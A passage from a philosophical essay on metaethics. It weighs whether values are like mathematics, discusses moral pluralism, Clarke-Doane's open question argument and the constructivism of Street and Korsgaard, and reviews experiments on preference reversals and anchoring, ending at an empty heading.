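However, the comparison doesn't show that anyone should be a realist about either subject. Someone who is surer that there are infinitely many primes than that the reliability challenge is fair will probably reject the challenge, and should then stop using it against moral realism. But people who are surer that the challenge is fair might follow Field and deny that there are mathematical facts of this kind, and they can then reject moral facts for the same reason. The argument from mathematics therefore helps moral realists only against opponents who won't give up mathematical realism.

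It also helps them more with some moral beliefs than with others. If pain is bad, people's belief that it is bad may be about as secure as their belief that 1 + 1 = 2. The question of whether Marta's brother should lie to the patient is more like a dispute about an axiom, because people could easily have thought otherwise and nobody can settle it with a proof.

The comparison may also fail for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Moral judgements seem to motivate people in a way that mathematical ones don't, so they might not be beliefs at all. Clarke-Doane adds that mathematicians can accept and study two sets of axioms that look incompatible. Marta's brother, by contrast, can't both lie to the patient and tell her the truth.

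## Whether moral questions, like some mathematical ones, have several right answers

The claim that values are like mathematics could mean at least three things, because branches of mathematics differ in whether their questions have one right answer. Most philosophers think every question in arithmetic has one, even if nobody can prove it. In pure geometry, the same sentence can be true in one system and false in another, and neither system is the correct one. Experts disagree about which of these descriptions fits set theory.

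### Arithmetic

Mathematicians can derive most familiar facts about whole numbers from a short list of rules, the Peano axioms. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no list of this kind is complete. If a list of axioms is consistent, contains enough arithmetic, and a computer could print it out, then it neither proves nor disproves some statements about whole numbers. Adding one of these statements as an axiom settles that statement, but the longer list still leaves others undecided.

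One of the undecided statements is about the axioms themselves. A computer could be programmed to work through every possible proof from the Peano axioms and stop if it found a proof that 0 = 1. Gödel found a way to express "this computer never stops" as a statement about whole numbers, and showed that the Peano axioms can't prove this statement if they are consistent. Most philosophers think the statement is still either true or false, because the computer would either stop or run forever.

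If moral questions are like this, there is one right answer to whether Marta's brother should lie to the patient, even if it doesn't follow from any list of principles that people could write down. This comparison fits the claim that people only partly know their values, but Gödel's theorem isn't evidence for that claim, because the theorem is about systems that contain arithmetic.

### Geometry

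Suppose two straight lines start from the ends of a one-metre line on flat ground and lean slightly towards each other, each at 89.5° to the first line. In the geometry people learn at school, they meet about 57 metres away. Euclid's parallel postulate says that lines which lean together like this always meet if they go on far enough. In hyperbolic geometry they needn't, and if the hyperbolic plane curves strongly enough, these two never will. Each geometry is consistent if the other is.

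In *Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane says that "Is the parallel postulate true?" is a misconceived question in pure mathematics. The postulate is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic ones, and nobody asks which are the genuine lines. Which geometry fits physical space is a different question, and astronomers can investigate it.

If moral questions are like this, lying to the patient is right in one system of ethics and wrong in another, and each system is accurate about its own subject. Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, points out that a question specifically about Euclidean lines has exactly one correct answer, as does a question about hyperbolic lines. So it is usually better to treat the brother's question as several questions, each with its own answer, than as one question with several right answers. People may not have made clear which of these questions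 they are asking.

### Set theory

Georg Cantor proved that there are more points on a line than whole numbers, although there are infinitely many of both. The continuum hypothesis says that no set has a size in between. Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can't disprove the hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they can't prove it either.

Some people think the hypothesis still has an answer, which better axioms might reveal. Others think there are many universes of sets, that the hypothesis is true in some and false in others, and that there is nothing more to find out. Cohen's method produced many different models of set theory, which seems to have encouraged the second view. Clarke-Doane quotes the set theorist Saharon Shelah, who wrote that a universe of sets seemed to him less like the Sun than like a human being, meaning that there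 are many such universes.

Two people could likewise accept all the same moral principles and agree that these don't settle whether to lie to a patient. One thinks there is still an answer to discover, and the other thinks any new principle would just be a choice. Proposing another principle won't end their dispute, because they would disagree about whether adopting it was a discovery or a choice.

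### Realism without objectivity

Clarke-Doane defines pluralism about a subject as the view that several rival concepts of the subject's kind are all true of something, independently of human minds or languages. A pluralist about sets therefore believes in more mathematical facts than a traditional realist does.

He therefore separates realism from objectivity. Realism about a subject is the view that its facts are independent of minds. For a subject to be objective in his sense, its questions must have unique answers, so that people can't resolve them by distinguishing two meanings of a word. Pure geometry can be real without being objective. His usage adds another sense of "objective" to those that already cause confusion in metaethics.

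Clarke-Doane thinks most of mathematics is like geometry, but he makes an exception for arithmetic. The nineteenth-century mathematician Leopold Kronecker reputedly said that God made the whole numbers and people made everything else. Clarke-Doane thinks people made neither, and that there is one set of whole numbers but countless variations on everything else.

Pluralists need this exception because they rely on the idea of consistency. They don't think contradictory theories are true of anything. But if the Peano axioms are consistent, someone can add "These axioms lead to a contradiction" to them without creating a contradiction. The enlarged theory is true of a structure with extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones, and one of these stands for the supposed proof that 0 = 1. If this structure were as good a standard as the ordinary numbers for what counts as a proof, there would be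 no plain fact about whether the Peano axioms are consistent, or whether the computer that searches for a contradiction would ever stop.

The physicist Sean Carroll replied that consistency isn't really the important question about a theory. But an inconsistent physical theory implies every statement, so it predicts every possible result of every experiment. If there is no plain fact about whether a theory is consistent, there is none about whether an experiment supports it. Carroll also suggested that what a real computer would find is a question about physical reality. Clarke-Doane answers that there is a fact about what the computer would do even if nobody builds it. This seems right, although Clarke-Doane takes seriously the possibility that the universe is finite. He says that nobody has yet explained what a proof would be for people who reject ordinary arithmetic for that reason.

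### How pluralism makes knowledge easier

Pluralism gives a neat answer to the reliability challenge, the demand to explain why people's beliefs would match such facts. The standard axioms of set theory do not settle whether a larger set always has more subsets than a smaller one. The set theorist Joel David Hamkins thinks mathematicians could easily have come to regard this as a basic principle and to find any universe of sets without it strange.

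These mathematicians might have been badly wrong if there is only one universe of sets, but if there are many, they would have correctly described a different one. If every theory they might have accepted is true of some universe, they would have been right even if their methods were unreliable.

Pluralism can explain how people come to have true beliefs about sets only if every consistent theory is true of some kind of set. Clarke-Doane notes that if there were only two kinds of set, anyone who believed a third theory would be wrong and would have no obvious way of finding out. Pluralism also doesn't explain how people know which theories are consistent, since that question has only one answer. Evolution may explain why people are right that one lion and another lion make two lions, but it is much harder to see how it would make them right about every possible proof in set theory.

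Pluralism has a drawback for mathematicians who want to know whether the continuum hypothesis is really true. They can ask which sets they have been talking about, or which are most useful to study, but on this view there is no further mathematical question to answer.

Moral pluralism might be even easier to defend than pluralism about sets, which requires extra objects. A moral pluralist only has to say that ordinary people and actions have extra properties. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a planet where people use the word "good" much as we do, but it refers to a different property. If our word refers to what has the best consequences and theirs refers to what follows certain rules, both communities could be right when they call different acts "good". Yudkowsky's pebble sorters are similar, since they know facts about correct heaps while humans know facts about what is right.

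If moral questions have several right answers, people could hardly have had false moral beliefs just by growing up with different principles. This may reassure a philosopher who worries about moral knowledge, but it doesn't help Marta's brother decide what to tell the patient.

### The new open question argument

G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that someone can know what an act is like in every descriptive respect and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Clarke-Doane extends this to moral facts themselves. Let "ought*" be a rival to "ought" that gives opposite advice about lying. His argument then goes roughly as follows:

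1. Suppose that Marta's brother ought to lie to the patient, and also that he ought* not to lie to her.
2. He could know both of these facts and still wonder whether to do what he ought to do or what he ought* to do.
3. If the first fact were enough to settle whether to lie, it would still be enough after he learned the second.
4. So the fact that he ought to lie doesn't settle whether to lie.
5. The same is true of any other fact about what is good, rational or supported by reasons.
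6. Moore's argument shows that descriptive facts don't settle it either.
7. So no fact settles what to do.

The fifth step is meant to stop the brother from appealing to a higher authority. He might say that he ought to follow "ought". He ought to, but he also ought* to follow "ought*". If he asks which he has most reason to follow, he can imagine a rival to "reason" as well.

Following Allan Gibbard, Clarke-Doane thinks the remaining question is what to do, and that people answer it with something like an intention rather than a belief. He argues that there can't be pluralism about this question because a person can do only one thing. He concludes that practical questions are objective even though no fact answers them, which is the opposite of his view of set theory.

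The third step looks vulnerable. Adding a premise to a proof never stops the conclusion from following, but a weather forecast that settles whether to take an umbrella can stop settling it once an equally good forecast conflicts with it. Clarke-Doane admits that the rule about proofs doesn't strictly apply, because "whether to lie" isn't a statement that could be true or false. His argument works best against realists who think a moral fact should settle what to do once and for all, and less well against those who think it does so only when nothing opposes it.

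### Should anyone care about "ought*"?

The brother might answer that he cares about what he ought to do, and that facts about something else are irrelevant. Eklund uses a silly example to show why this reply has some force. In it, people ought+ to do whatever they ought to do, except help someone across the street on a Thursday. There is such a property, but knowing about it wouldn't make anyone hesitate to help on a Thursday.

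To avoid this problem, Eklund requires the rival concept to have the same "normative role" as ours, which means that it guides decisions in the same way. People who use "ought*" would do what they think they ought* to do, and would resent those who didn't. This has to be part of what their word means, not just a result of their moral opinions. If such a concept is possible, it seems dogmatic to insist on following ours. But it isn't obvious that it is possible, because a word's role in guiding decisions might determine which acts it is true of, so that two words with the same role would always be true of the same acts.

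Eklund also disputes the claim that practical questions are objective because people can do only one thing. Suppose the brother lies to his patient, and a colleague in exactly the same position tells hers the truth. Each did one thing, but it doesn't follow that either did the correct thing, or that there was a correct thing to do. Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, similarly asks why taking a stand on a practical question would commit anyone to thinking it has an objective answer.

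These objections seem to show decisively that practical questions are not objective in any sense that would interest a moral realist, but they do not undermine the rest of the argument.

### An outrageous truth

Risberg, in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, reaches much the same conclusion without using rival concepts such as "value*" or "good*". This is an advantage, because some philosophers don't think these terms mean anything.

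Suppose that telling a lie would prevent great suffering, and that telling the truth would cause even more. Suppose also that, all things considered, people ought never to lie, whatever the consequences. Someone who knew this might tell the truth because they ought to, decide to lie anyway, or be unable to decide. If they can't decide, they must be undecided about something other than what they ought to do, because they already know that.

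Risberg concludes that questions about what people ought to do can have true answers, but the question of what to do has none. On his view, someone undecided about what to do lacks an intention, not knowledge. Because he combines a view of moral judgements that is compatible with realism with a non-cognitivist view of decisions, he avoids the difficulty non-cognitivists have in explaining moral uncertainty.

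If the two questions are different, it may seem odd that people deciding what to do so often ask what they ought to do. Risberg suggests that some people haven't noticed the difference and that others are curious about moral truths. People also often want to do the right thing, so finding out what it is helps them get what they want. The last explanation is the most convincing, and it means moral knowledge could matter a great deal in practice even if it never settles a decision by itself.

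Berry's main objection would apply here too. She suggests that anyone who understands the word "ought" and sincerely accepts that they ought to lie will intend to lie, unless they are conflicted or weak-willed. If the brother learned about "ought*" and began to hesitate, he would be reconsidering whether he really ought to lie. Similarly, someone who finds Risberg's rule about lying outrageous may not fully believe it, even for the sake of argument.

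Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, considers the related reply that knowing what one ought to do just is settling what to do. He answers that if "settling" describes a fact, there is a rival fact about settling*, and the brother can ask which to go by. If it expresses a commitment, then the commitment, not knowledge, closed the question. The second objection seems stronger than the first, but even it has less force against Berry, who could say that the belief and the commitment come together for anyone who understands the word.

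### Expecting rain

In Sarah McGrath's example, knowing that it will rain tomorrow seems to settle whether to expect rain. So the idea of a fact that settles what to do at least makes sense.

Clarke-Doane replies that "It will rain" doesn't imply "I ought to expect rain", and that a person could even question the rules of logic that take them from one belief to another. This doesn't quite meet the point, because knowing that it will rain already involves expecting rain, with no further step needed. But this also limits how much the example helps the realist, since knowing that one ought to lie would settle whether to lie in the same way only if it already involved intending to lie. Berry suggests that it does, and Risberg denies it.

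McGrath also objects that "ought" may have no rivals. Some philosophers think nothing could be almost like consciousness without being consciousness, and the same may be true of goodness. Clarke-Doane answers that even if there is only one set of moral facts, people can still ask whether to consult it. Someone who sees a child drowning needs to know that the child is in danger and that they can help, but not that helping would be good. A person who stopped to check that would have what Bernard Williams called "one thought too many".

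That is a good reason to doubt that people always need moral knowledge to decide, but it doesn't show that such knowledge would fail to settle a decision if they had it. A realist can also say that the child's danger makes helping right, so a person who responds to the danger is already responding to what matters morally. McGrath suggests that moral theories might explain why certain acts are the things to do, without being part of the deliberation. Clarke-Doane objects that this would make ethics no more practical than psychology.

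### Are values unlike mathematics?

If the argument works, it applies to every kind of fact. A set theorist who knows exactly which universes satisfy the continuum hypothesis still has to decide which ones to study, and she can't do that by proving a theorem. Clarke-Doane thinks the objective questions that remain in subjects like logic and metaphysics are also practical ones. So the gap he describes between knowing something and deciding what to do about it doesn't distinguish moral facts from mathematical ones.

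One difference is that the set theorist can study both kinds of universe, while Marta's brother has to choose. People also study ethics largely to decide how to act, so they notice the gap there more than in geometry.

The argument therefore shows at most that moral facts can't do everything some realists wanted them to do. Risberg accepts that his view is compatible with moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, though he thinks it weakens one reason for believing in them. The argument is even less of a threat to facts about what people care about. Marta could be right that she had loved teaching all along and still have to decide whether to leave the firm.

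Pluralism more directly threatens the claim that moral questions have a single answer, but only if people's words and reactions fail to pick out one "ought" among several. Eklund points out that even if there are many kinds of set, people who argue about sets may nearly always mean the same ones. Likewise, the brother and his colleague might mean the same thing by "ought" and disagree about a question with one answer. Or they might mean slightly different things, and both be right about what they "ought" to do. We can't tell which is true just from the existence of many moral-like properties. We would also need to know how the two doctors use the word and which arguments would change their minds.

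## Values as constructed from a person's own standpoint

Constructivists hold that what a person ought to do depends on what follows from the values they already have. Suppose two doctors disagree about what they ought to do for a patient, though they mean the same thing by "ought" and agree on every medical fact. A constructivist would still need to know what else each doctor values before saying who is right, because their values may differ.

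Sharon Street gave the best-known statement of this view in 2008. She holds that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if, and because, the judgement that it is a reason "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons. Her 2010 paper *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* describes constructivism in terms of the "practical standpoint", the point of view of any creature that takes some things to be good or bad, required or optional. On this account, a claim about value is true for a person if it follows from their practical standpoint together with the non-evaluative facts.

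### The calculator

The blog post *What is Contructivism in Metaethics? (Part 1)* (2010) illustrates this with Ann, who values counting blades of grass. Suppose she has divided a lawn into 900 squares, counted the blades in each, and now has to add up 900 numbers. She makes so many slips on paper that only a calculator will give her the right total. On Street's view, Ann has a reason to buy one:

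1. Ann judges that she has conclusive reason to get the total right.
2. She can't get it right without a calculator.
3. Anyone who judges that they have conclusive reason to do something is committed to having a reason to take the necessary means.
4. So Ann has a reason to get a calculator.

Ann has this reason even if she hasn't noticed the second fact. If she says she has no reason to buy a calculator, she is wrong by her own standards.

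Street thinks the third step describes part of what judging is, just as having a child is part of what being a parent is, and doesn't add a value of her own. If Ann knew she needed a calculator and still said, in full awareness, that she had no reason at all to get one, Street would conclude that Ann didn't really judge that she had conclusive reason to get the total right.

This theory doesn't require an ideal adviser. Greif (2025) explains in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* that the construction isn't a process in anybody's mind. Ann's reasons already follow from her values, just as the 900 numbers have a sum before she adds them. A constructivist therefore doesn't have to work out what would happen to Ann if she lived every possible life, or whether she read a novel before or after making a friend.

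This view also leaves people plenty to discover about their own values. Suppose Marta's brother thinks that patients should make their own decisions about treatment, and this patient can't do so unless she knows her diagnosis. He then has a reason to tell her, even if he has never connected the two thoughts. A friend who knows him well might notice the reason before he does.

### Rawls's moral starting points

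Rawls's theory started from the moral idea that citizens are free and equal. He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know whether they were rich or poor, talented or untalented, religious or not. In his view, the fact that people would choose those principles in that situation makes them just.

He compared this with gambling. Suppose four friends bring £20 each and bet on coin tosses all evening. One goes home with £65 and another with nothing. If the bets were fair, so is the result, because there is no separate standard for how much each should have won. In a criminal trial, by contrast, a jury can follow every rule and still convict an innocent woman, because whether she committed the crime doesn't depend on the trial.

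Rawls had to decide what would make the choice of principles fair. He imagined people choosing without knowing their own wealth or talents, because he thought these shouldn't influence the principles. That is a moral judgement, and the choice itself doesn't justify it. Street calls theories that start from such judgements "restricted". A realist could accept all of Rawls's theory and add that its starting points are true whatever anyone thinks.

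Thomas Scanlon's theory is also restricted. He thinks an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, but he denies that all facts about reasons are constructed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that any procedure for constructing them needs judgements about reasons as inputs.

Rawls might not have minded leaving the deeper question open, because he wanted citizens who disagree about values to be able to settle political disputes without accusing each other of failing to see the moral truth. But a constructivist who wants to explain *all* value can't start from moral premises.

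### From valuing anything to valuing humanity

Korsgaard tried to derive morality from the bare fact that people value things. Her argument, from 1996, goes roughly like this:

1. People can step back from any desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
2. They answer by appealing to some idea of who they are, such as a parent, an artist or a citizen.
3. Such a role gives a person reasons only if she endorses it, and she could give up any particular role.
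4. She can't give up all of them, because she would then have no reason to do anything. She needs some role because she is a creature that acts on reasons, which is what Korsgaard means by her "humanity".
5. So if she values anything, she must value her own humanity.
6. Other people have the same humanity, so she must value it in them too.

If this argument works, Marta's brother can't consistently care about anything while treating his patient as a mere nuisance. A Mafia member would be making a mistake by his own standards, because his loyalty to the gang conflicts with something he has to value to be loyal to anyone.

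Critics have attacked the fifth step because a condition of something's value needn't be valuable itself. Medicine is valuable only because people fall ill, but that doesn't make illness valuable. Similarly, humanity could have no value itself even though it makes it possible for people to value things.

The sixth step is no easier to defend. An egoist could value his own ability to act on reasons because it is his. Korsgaard argues that reasons, like the meanings of words, can't be private, so others must be able to share them. But people can understand a reason without sharing it, as when a chess player knows why her opponent wants to take her queen but has no reason to help.

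Korsgaard answers the objection about conditions by arguing that some principles are part of what it is to act at all. In her view, just as a building that can't shelter anyone isn't a house, someone who doesn't follow the principles of practical reason isn't really an agent.

### The shmagent

In 2006, Enoch objected that a person might not care whether they were an agent. Even if acting requires valuing humanity, someone could reply that he is happy to be a "shmagent", who does much the same things as an agent but without the aims that would make them count as actions. Telling him that he isn't an agent would give him no reason to value humanity, just as telling a man that his building isn't a house without a roof gives him no reason to add one if he wanted a walled garden.

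Defenders of Korsgaard's strategy, such as Luca Ferrero, reply that people can't give up agency the way they can give up building houses. Anyone who asks "Why should I be an agent?" is asking for a reason, and weighing reasons is something agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to avoid an activity doesn't give someone a reason to care about its aims. For example, a prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day might not care about checkmate.

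The reply probably shows that nobody can reason their way out of agency. This would help Korsgaard only if agency required morality, but plenty of ruthless people make plans, weigh reasons and carry out their decisions. If they are agents, agency doesn't require valuing other people's humanity. If they aren't, people can live, argue and get what they want without being agents, and they can sensibly ask why they should become agents.

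### Street's Humean version

Street calls her version "Humean", after David Hume, because she doesn't think that valuing something, by itself, commits a person to any particular morality. The conclusions that follow depend on the values the person starts with.

She imagines two simple creatures, one that values only its own survival and one that values only its own death. Both come across a poisonous plant. The first has a reason to leave it alone and the second has a reason to eat it, whether or not they know about the poison. Neither is wrong to value what it does, because neither has any other value that could count against it.

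The same goes for the perfectly consistent Caligula. According to Greif, this means that "Is it wrong to torture children for fun?" has no answer until someone specifies whose standpoint is meant. But on Street's view, the answer doesn't depend on who is speaking. When Marta and her sister argue about what Ann has reason to do, *Ann's* standpoint settles it, so they can't both be right.

Street isn't alarmed by this sort of relativism. She argues that love is just as compelling even though people might never have met the person they love, and that the same could be true of moral commitments. But some people feel just as strongly about a feud, and the philosopher Michael Bratman objects that how strongly love moves people doesn't settle whether it has any authority over them.

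Street has claimed that one conclusion, constructivism itself, follows from every standpoint, because her evolutionary argument against realism would give anyone conclusive reason to accept it. Guardo points out in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* that Street also thinks people's reasons for *belief* depend on their standpoints, so somebody who saw no merit in simpler scientific explanations might have no reason to accept her argument. Guardo adds that the realists Street argues with do care about such things, so she may still persuade them.

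A more serious question is whether Street's version starts from no values at all. Berker (2013), in the seminar handout *Applications in Metaethics*, tests this with a judgement about someone else. Suppose Marta's sister judges that Marta must get back to the law firm today, and the only way is by train. By the sister's standards, Marta has a reason to catch the train, but it doesn't follow that Marta really has one. So when Ann's own standards imply that she has a reason to buy a calculator, we need a further assumption to conclude that she really does. Berker thinks this assumption is itself a judgement about what people have reason to do.

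Street could say that her theory is a claim about what reasons are, and that she argues for it by ruling out the alternatives. That would be a fair answer, but it means her theory doesn't follow just from understanding what it is to value something.

### Constructive mathematics

If truths about value are those that follow from a person's standpoint, then questions that the standpoint doesn't settle have no answer. Some mathematicians hold a similar view of mathematics. In the early twentieth century, L. E. J. Brouwer argued that mathematical objects are mental constructions. In the constructive mathematics that grew out of his work, a statement is true only if it can be proved, and false only if it can be proved to lead to a contradiction. Constructive mathematicians therefore don't assume "P or not P" for every statement P.

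Anyone can check whether 1,957 is prime in a finite number of steps. But Brouwer used the example of whether the sequence 0123456789 ever appears in the digits of pi. A search might find it, but no search, however long, could show that it never appears. Other mathematicians would say that it either appears or doesn't, but Brouwer wouldn't assume this. In 1997, a computer found the sequence more than 17 billion digits in.

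Mathematicians lose some proofs if they stop assuming "P or not P". One is a quick proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 to the power of √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power of √2 gives 2, which is rational, so that is an example. A constructive mathematician rejects this proof because it doesn't show which of the two is the example.

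The brother might reason in a similar way. Either he should tell the patient the truth today or he shouldn't. If he should, he ought to ring her daughter first, so the patient has company when she hears it. If he shouldn't, he ought to ring the daughter to discuss when to tell her. So he should ring the daughter either way. If his values don't settle whether to tell the patient today, a strict constructivist can't accept the first step, although ringing the daughter still seems sensible.

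Part of the original claim holds. Some questions about what is valuable for Marta have answers that don't depend on her present opinion, and she can learn some of these answers by working out what follows from her values. But if nothing she cares about favours teaching over her garden or the other way round, there is no fact about which matters more.

The comparison with constructive mathematics is also misleading, because Street accepts that there may sometimes be no fact about what someone's reasons are. Constructive mathematicians decline to assume that every statement is either true or false, but they never say that a particular statement is neither, since that would mean denying both the statement and its denial, which is a contradiction.

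Another difference is that people often live with conflicting values, whereas mathematicians who discover that their axioms contradict each other drop at least one, because anything can be proved from contradictory axioms. A constructivist therefore has to say what follows from values that conflict.

### What belongs to the standpoint

Marta's story shows why it matters what counts as part of a standpoint. If her standpoint contained only judgements she would have put into words, for eighteen years it included legal work but not teaching, and her sister is right that the illness changed her. If it also included the pleasure she took in her Thursday afternoons, Marta may have been wrong about herself all along.

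Berker notes that Street treats valuing something as judging that one has reason to promote it. On this view, the woman who wants her colleague to suffer, but wishes she didn't want this, doesn't think the suffering would be good, so her spite gives her no reason to bring it about. Marta's case is harder for this view to explain, because she made no such judgement about teaching.

Street does include judgements that people haven't consciously made, as long as their other judgements imply them. A woman who judges that she must get to Rome at once has implicitly judged that she has a reason to take a plane, if that is the only way to get there in time. Nothing else Marta believed about her life implied her love of teaching. In later work, Street uses "valuing" for a much wider range of attitudes and experiences, which would include the Thursday afternoons but might also include the spite.

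### When values conflict

In one of Street's examples, which Berker calls the case of Beth, a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and also conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. The chili contains peanuts, and without knowing it she has a fatal allergy to them. The two judgements can't both be correct. Street says the deeper one takes priority, and a judgement's depth depends on how strongly Beth holds it and how central it is to everything else she values. The judgement about living a long, healthy life is deeper, so on Street's view Beth has conclusive reason not to eat the chili.

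Hardly anyone would disagree about Beth, but the rule that deeper values come first needs a defence. Street can't say that people *ought* to follow it, because that would be a value of her own. She says instead that a person's deepest values are the most truly theirs. Berker and Greif both doubt that this follows from what valuing is. Greif imagines a smoker who cares more about his health than about smoking, but starts from his love of smoking and concludes that he needn't live long. This smoker is still valuing something, even though he is thinking badly.

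The rule can also be unclear. Suppose the brother's commitment to honesty has a strength of 8, and three values that favour lying have a strength of 4 each. Honesty is the strongest single value, but the other three add up to 12. Greif argues that we can't work out from the idea of valuing alone whether to add them up. His own example is a lesbian whose sexual orientation conflicts with her religion, her fear of rejection and several other values, and it would be disturbing if her reasons depended on a sum that nobody knew how to do.

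*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* (Levy, 2019) raises a different problem. Suppose you judge that you ought to have soup for lunch rather than salad, and also that you ought to have salad rather than soup. You hold both judgements equally weakly and know they conflict. On Street's view, neither then counts as a real judgement, so neither gives you a reason. Both dishes are tasty and filling, but those features give you no reason if you don't take them to be reasons. You therefore seem to have no reason to order either dish.

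Under Street's rule, judging that you ought to have lunch doesn't give you a reason to choose either dish, because the rule gives people reasons only for *necessary* means, and you could have the other dish instead. Ann's calculator isn't necessary either if an abacus would do just as well. Widening the rule to cover any means that would work has a nasty result, since you would then have some reason to kill yourself to end your hunger.

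Levy concludes that constructivists can't solve the problem. The problem probably arises less often than this conclusion suggests, because most people who can't choose between soup and salad do think that being tasty counts in favour of a dish. They have reasons to choose either one, but no answer about which to prefer. For them, constructivism implies the ordinary conclusion that either will do.

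### Room for deep error

Street writes that any mistakes a person makes about reasons "will, in the end, be on her own terms". Greif thinks this leaves less room for error than she claims. In his example, Alex values his health and his plans for old age, and these values imply that he should stop smoking. He knows this, but says "To hell with it!" and keeps smoking. He might be giving his health too little weight by his own standards, or he might have changed his standards, in which case he isn't making a mistake. Greif argues that constructivists have no way to tell these two cases apart, so they can't claim that people ever underestimate their own values.

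This conclusion is too strong. If Alex hides his cigarettes from his children and tries to quit every January, his behavior is evidence that his values haven't changed. Even if no evidence settled the matter, there could still be a difference between breaking a rule and dropping it. But Greif does show that constructivists need a fuller account of what makes a value someone's own than Street's formula provides.

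His other examples are stronger objections to constructivism. Suppose Alex used to belong to the Ku Klux Klan and now bitterly regrets it. If he already valued kindness and equality, or had false beliefs about the people he hated, he was mistaken by his own standards at the time. But suppose he was a racist at heart, with no false beliefs and no values that counted against his racism. Constructivism implies that he had no conclusive reason at the time to leave the Klan. On this view, he can hate what he did, and his present values can give him reasons to make amends, but he can't truly say that he should have known better.

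Mistakes can also change what is correct. Suppose honesty follows from the brother's other values, but he mistakenly concludes that it doesn't and gradually stops caring about it. His remaining values may then no longer imply that he should tell patients the truth, in which case his mistake has made his conclusion correct. Yudkowsky's pill, which makes people want to kill, is a more extreme example. If it replaced all of a man's values, he would have reason to kill on Street's view, but not on Yudkowsky's.

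A constructivist could avoid some of these results by basing a person's reasons on their values over a whole lifetime, or on values they acquired without drugs or bad reasoning. But someone would have to choose among these standards, and the man who has taken the pill would have no reason, based on his own values, to accept any of them.

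## Experiments on whether preferences are formed when people are asked

Constructivists work out what follows from the values a person already has, but some psychologists doubt that people have many preferences already formed. If someone asks how much you would pay for a bottle of wine, these psychologists think you usually have no figure in memory and put one together from whatever comes to mind. A slightly different question might have brought other things to mind.

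Psychologists call this the construction of preference. It is a claim about how people arrive at an answer, while constructivism, despite the similar name, is about what makes an answer true. People could make up their answers on the spot and still get them right or wrong, as Ann could with the total for her lawn.

Many of the experiments concern gambles and household goods, which people mostly want as means to other things. These experiments are only indirect evidence about values, and people may have firmer views about honesty than about keyboards. Two lines of research test moral opinions directly.

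### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both were worth about $3.95 on average. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

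The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but then usually asked a higher price for the riskier one. Of the 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Choosing the riskier bet but asking a higher price for the safer one was rare, and 144 students never did it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use one method to price a bet and another to choose between two bets. Someone setting a price starts with the amount they could win, $16, and lowers it to allow for the poor odds, but not by enough. Someone choosing can compare the odds directly and has no such starting point.

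Random mistakes don't easily explain the pattern. In the simplest model, students prefer the same bet in both tasks and sometimes give the wrong answer by accident. The version of this model that best fits the data implies that the two kinds of mismatch should be equally common, but in the experiment 42.5% of all responses showed the expected mismatch and 3.1% showed the opposite one.

The researchers then tested 14 students individually, with real winnings and three rounds of answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic describe an interview with one student who had chosen a near-certain 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 in all three rounds. He had priced the near-certain bet at 400 each time, but the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. If he bought the riskier bet for 550, swapped it for the bet he preferred and sold that for 400, he would have no bet and 150 fewer points.

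The researchers interviewed 11 students whose preferences had reversed and pressed them to change their answers. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how their answers could lose them points. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They expected real money to make people more careful. But among people who chose the safer bet, the share of reversals was 70% when payment depended on their answers and 56% when it did not.

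### Prices from social security numbers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. The 20% of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the 20% with the lowest offered $16.

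Students still offered more for a better wine than for an ordinary one, whatever their numbers were. So the experiment gives some reason to think people can rank the wines, but much less reason to think that a bottle has a definite money value for them.

In another of the six experiments, 132 students heard an unpleasant noise through headphones. The researchers asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. When the students later named their own prices for hearing it, the 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40.

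A starting question can even affect whether people think they should pay or be paid. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, by the same researchers, describes offering students a poetry reading by one of their professors. Students who were first asked whether they would pay $10 to attend then offered about $1, $2 and $3 for a short, medium and long reading. Students who were first asked whether they would attend if they were paid $10 wanted to be paid about $1.30, $2.70 and $4.80. In both groups, the amounts rose with the length of the reading.

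Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. They also explained why a single striking result deserves caution. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, and their experiments detect 80% of the true effects and wrongly find an effect for 5% of the false ideas. They will report 80 true effects and 45 false ones, so only 64% of the reported effects will be true. Of the effects that then pass one independent replication, about 97% will be true.

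A 2021 meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides found that irrelevant numbers, or anchors, have a moderate average effect on the prices people give. The effect is probably real, but smaller than the keyboard experiment suggests.

### Defending the opposite opinion

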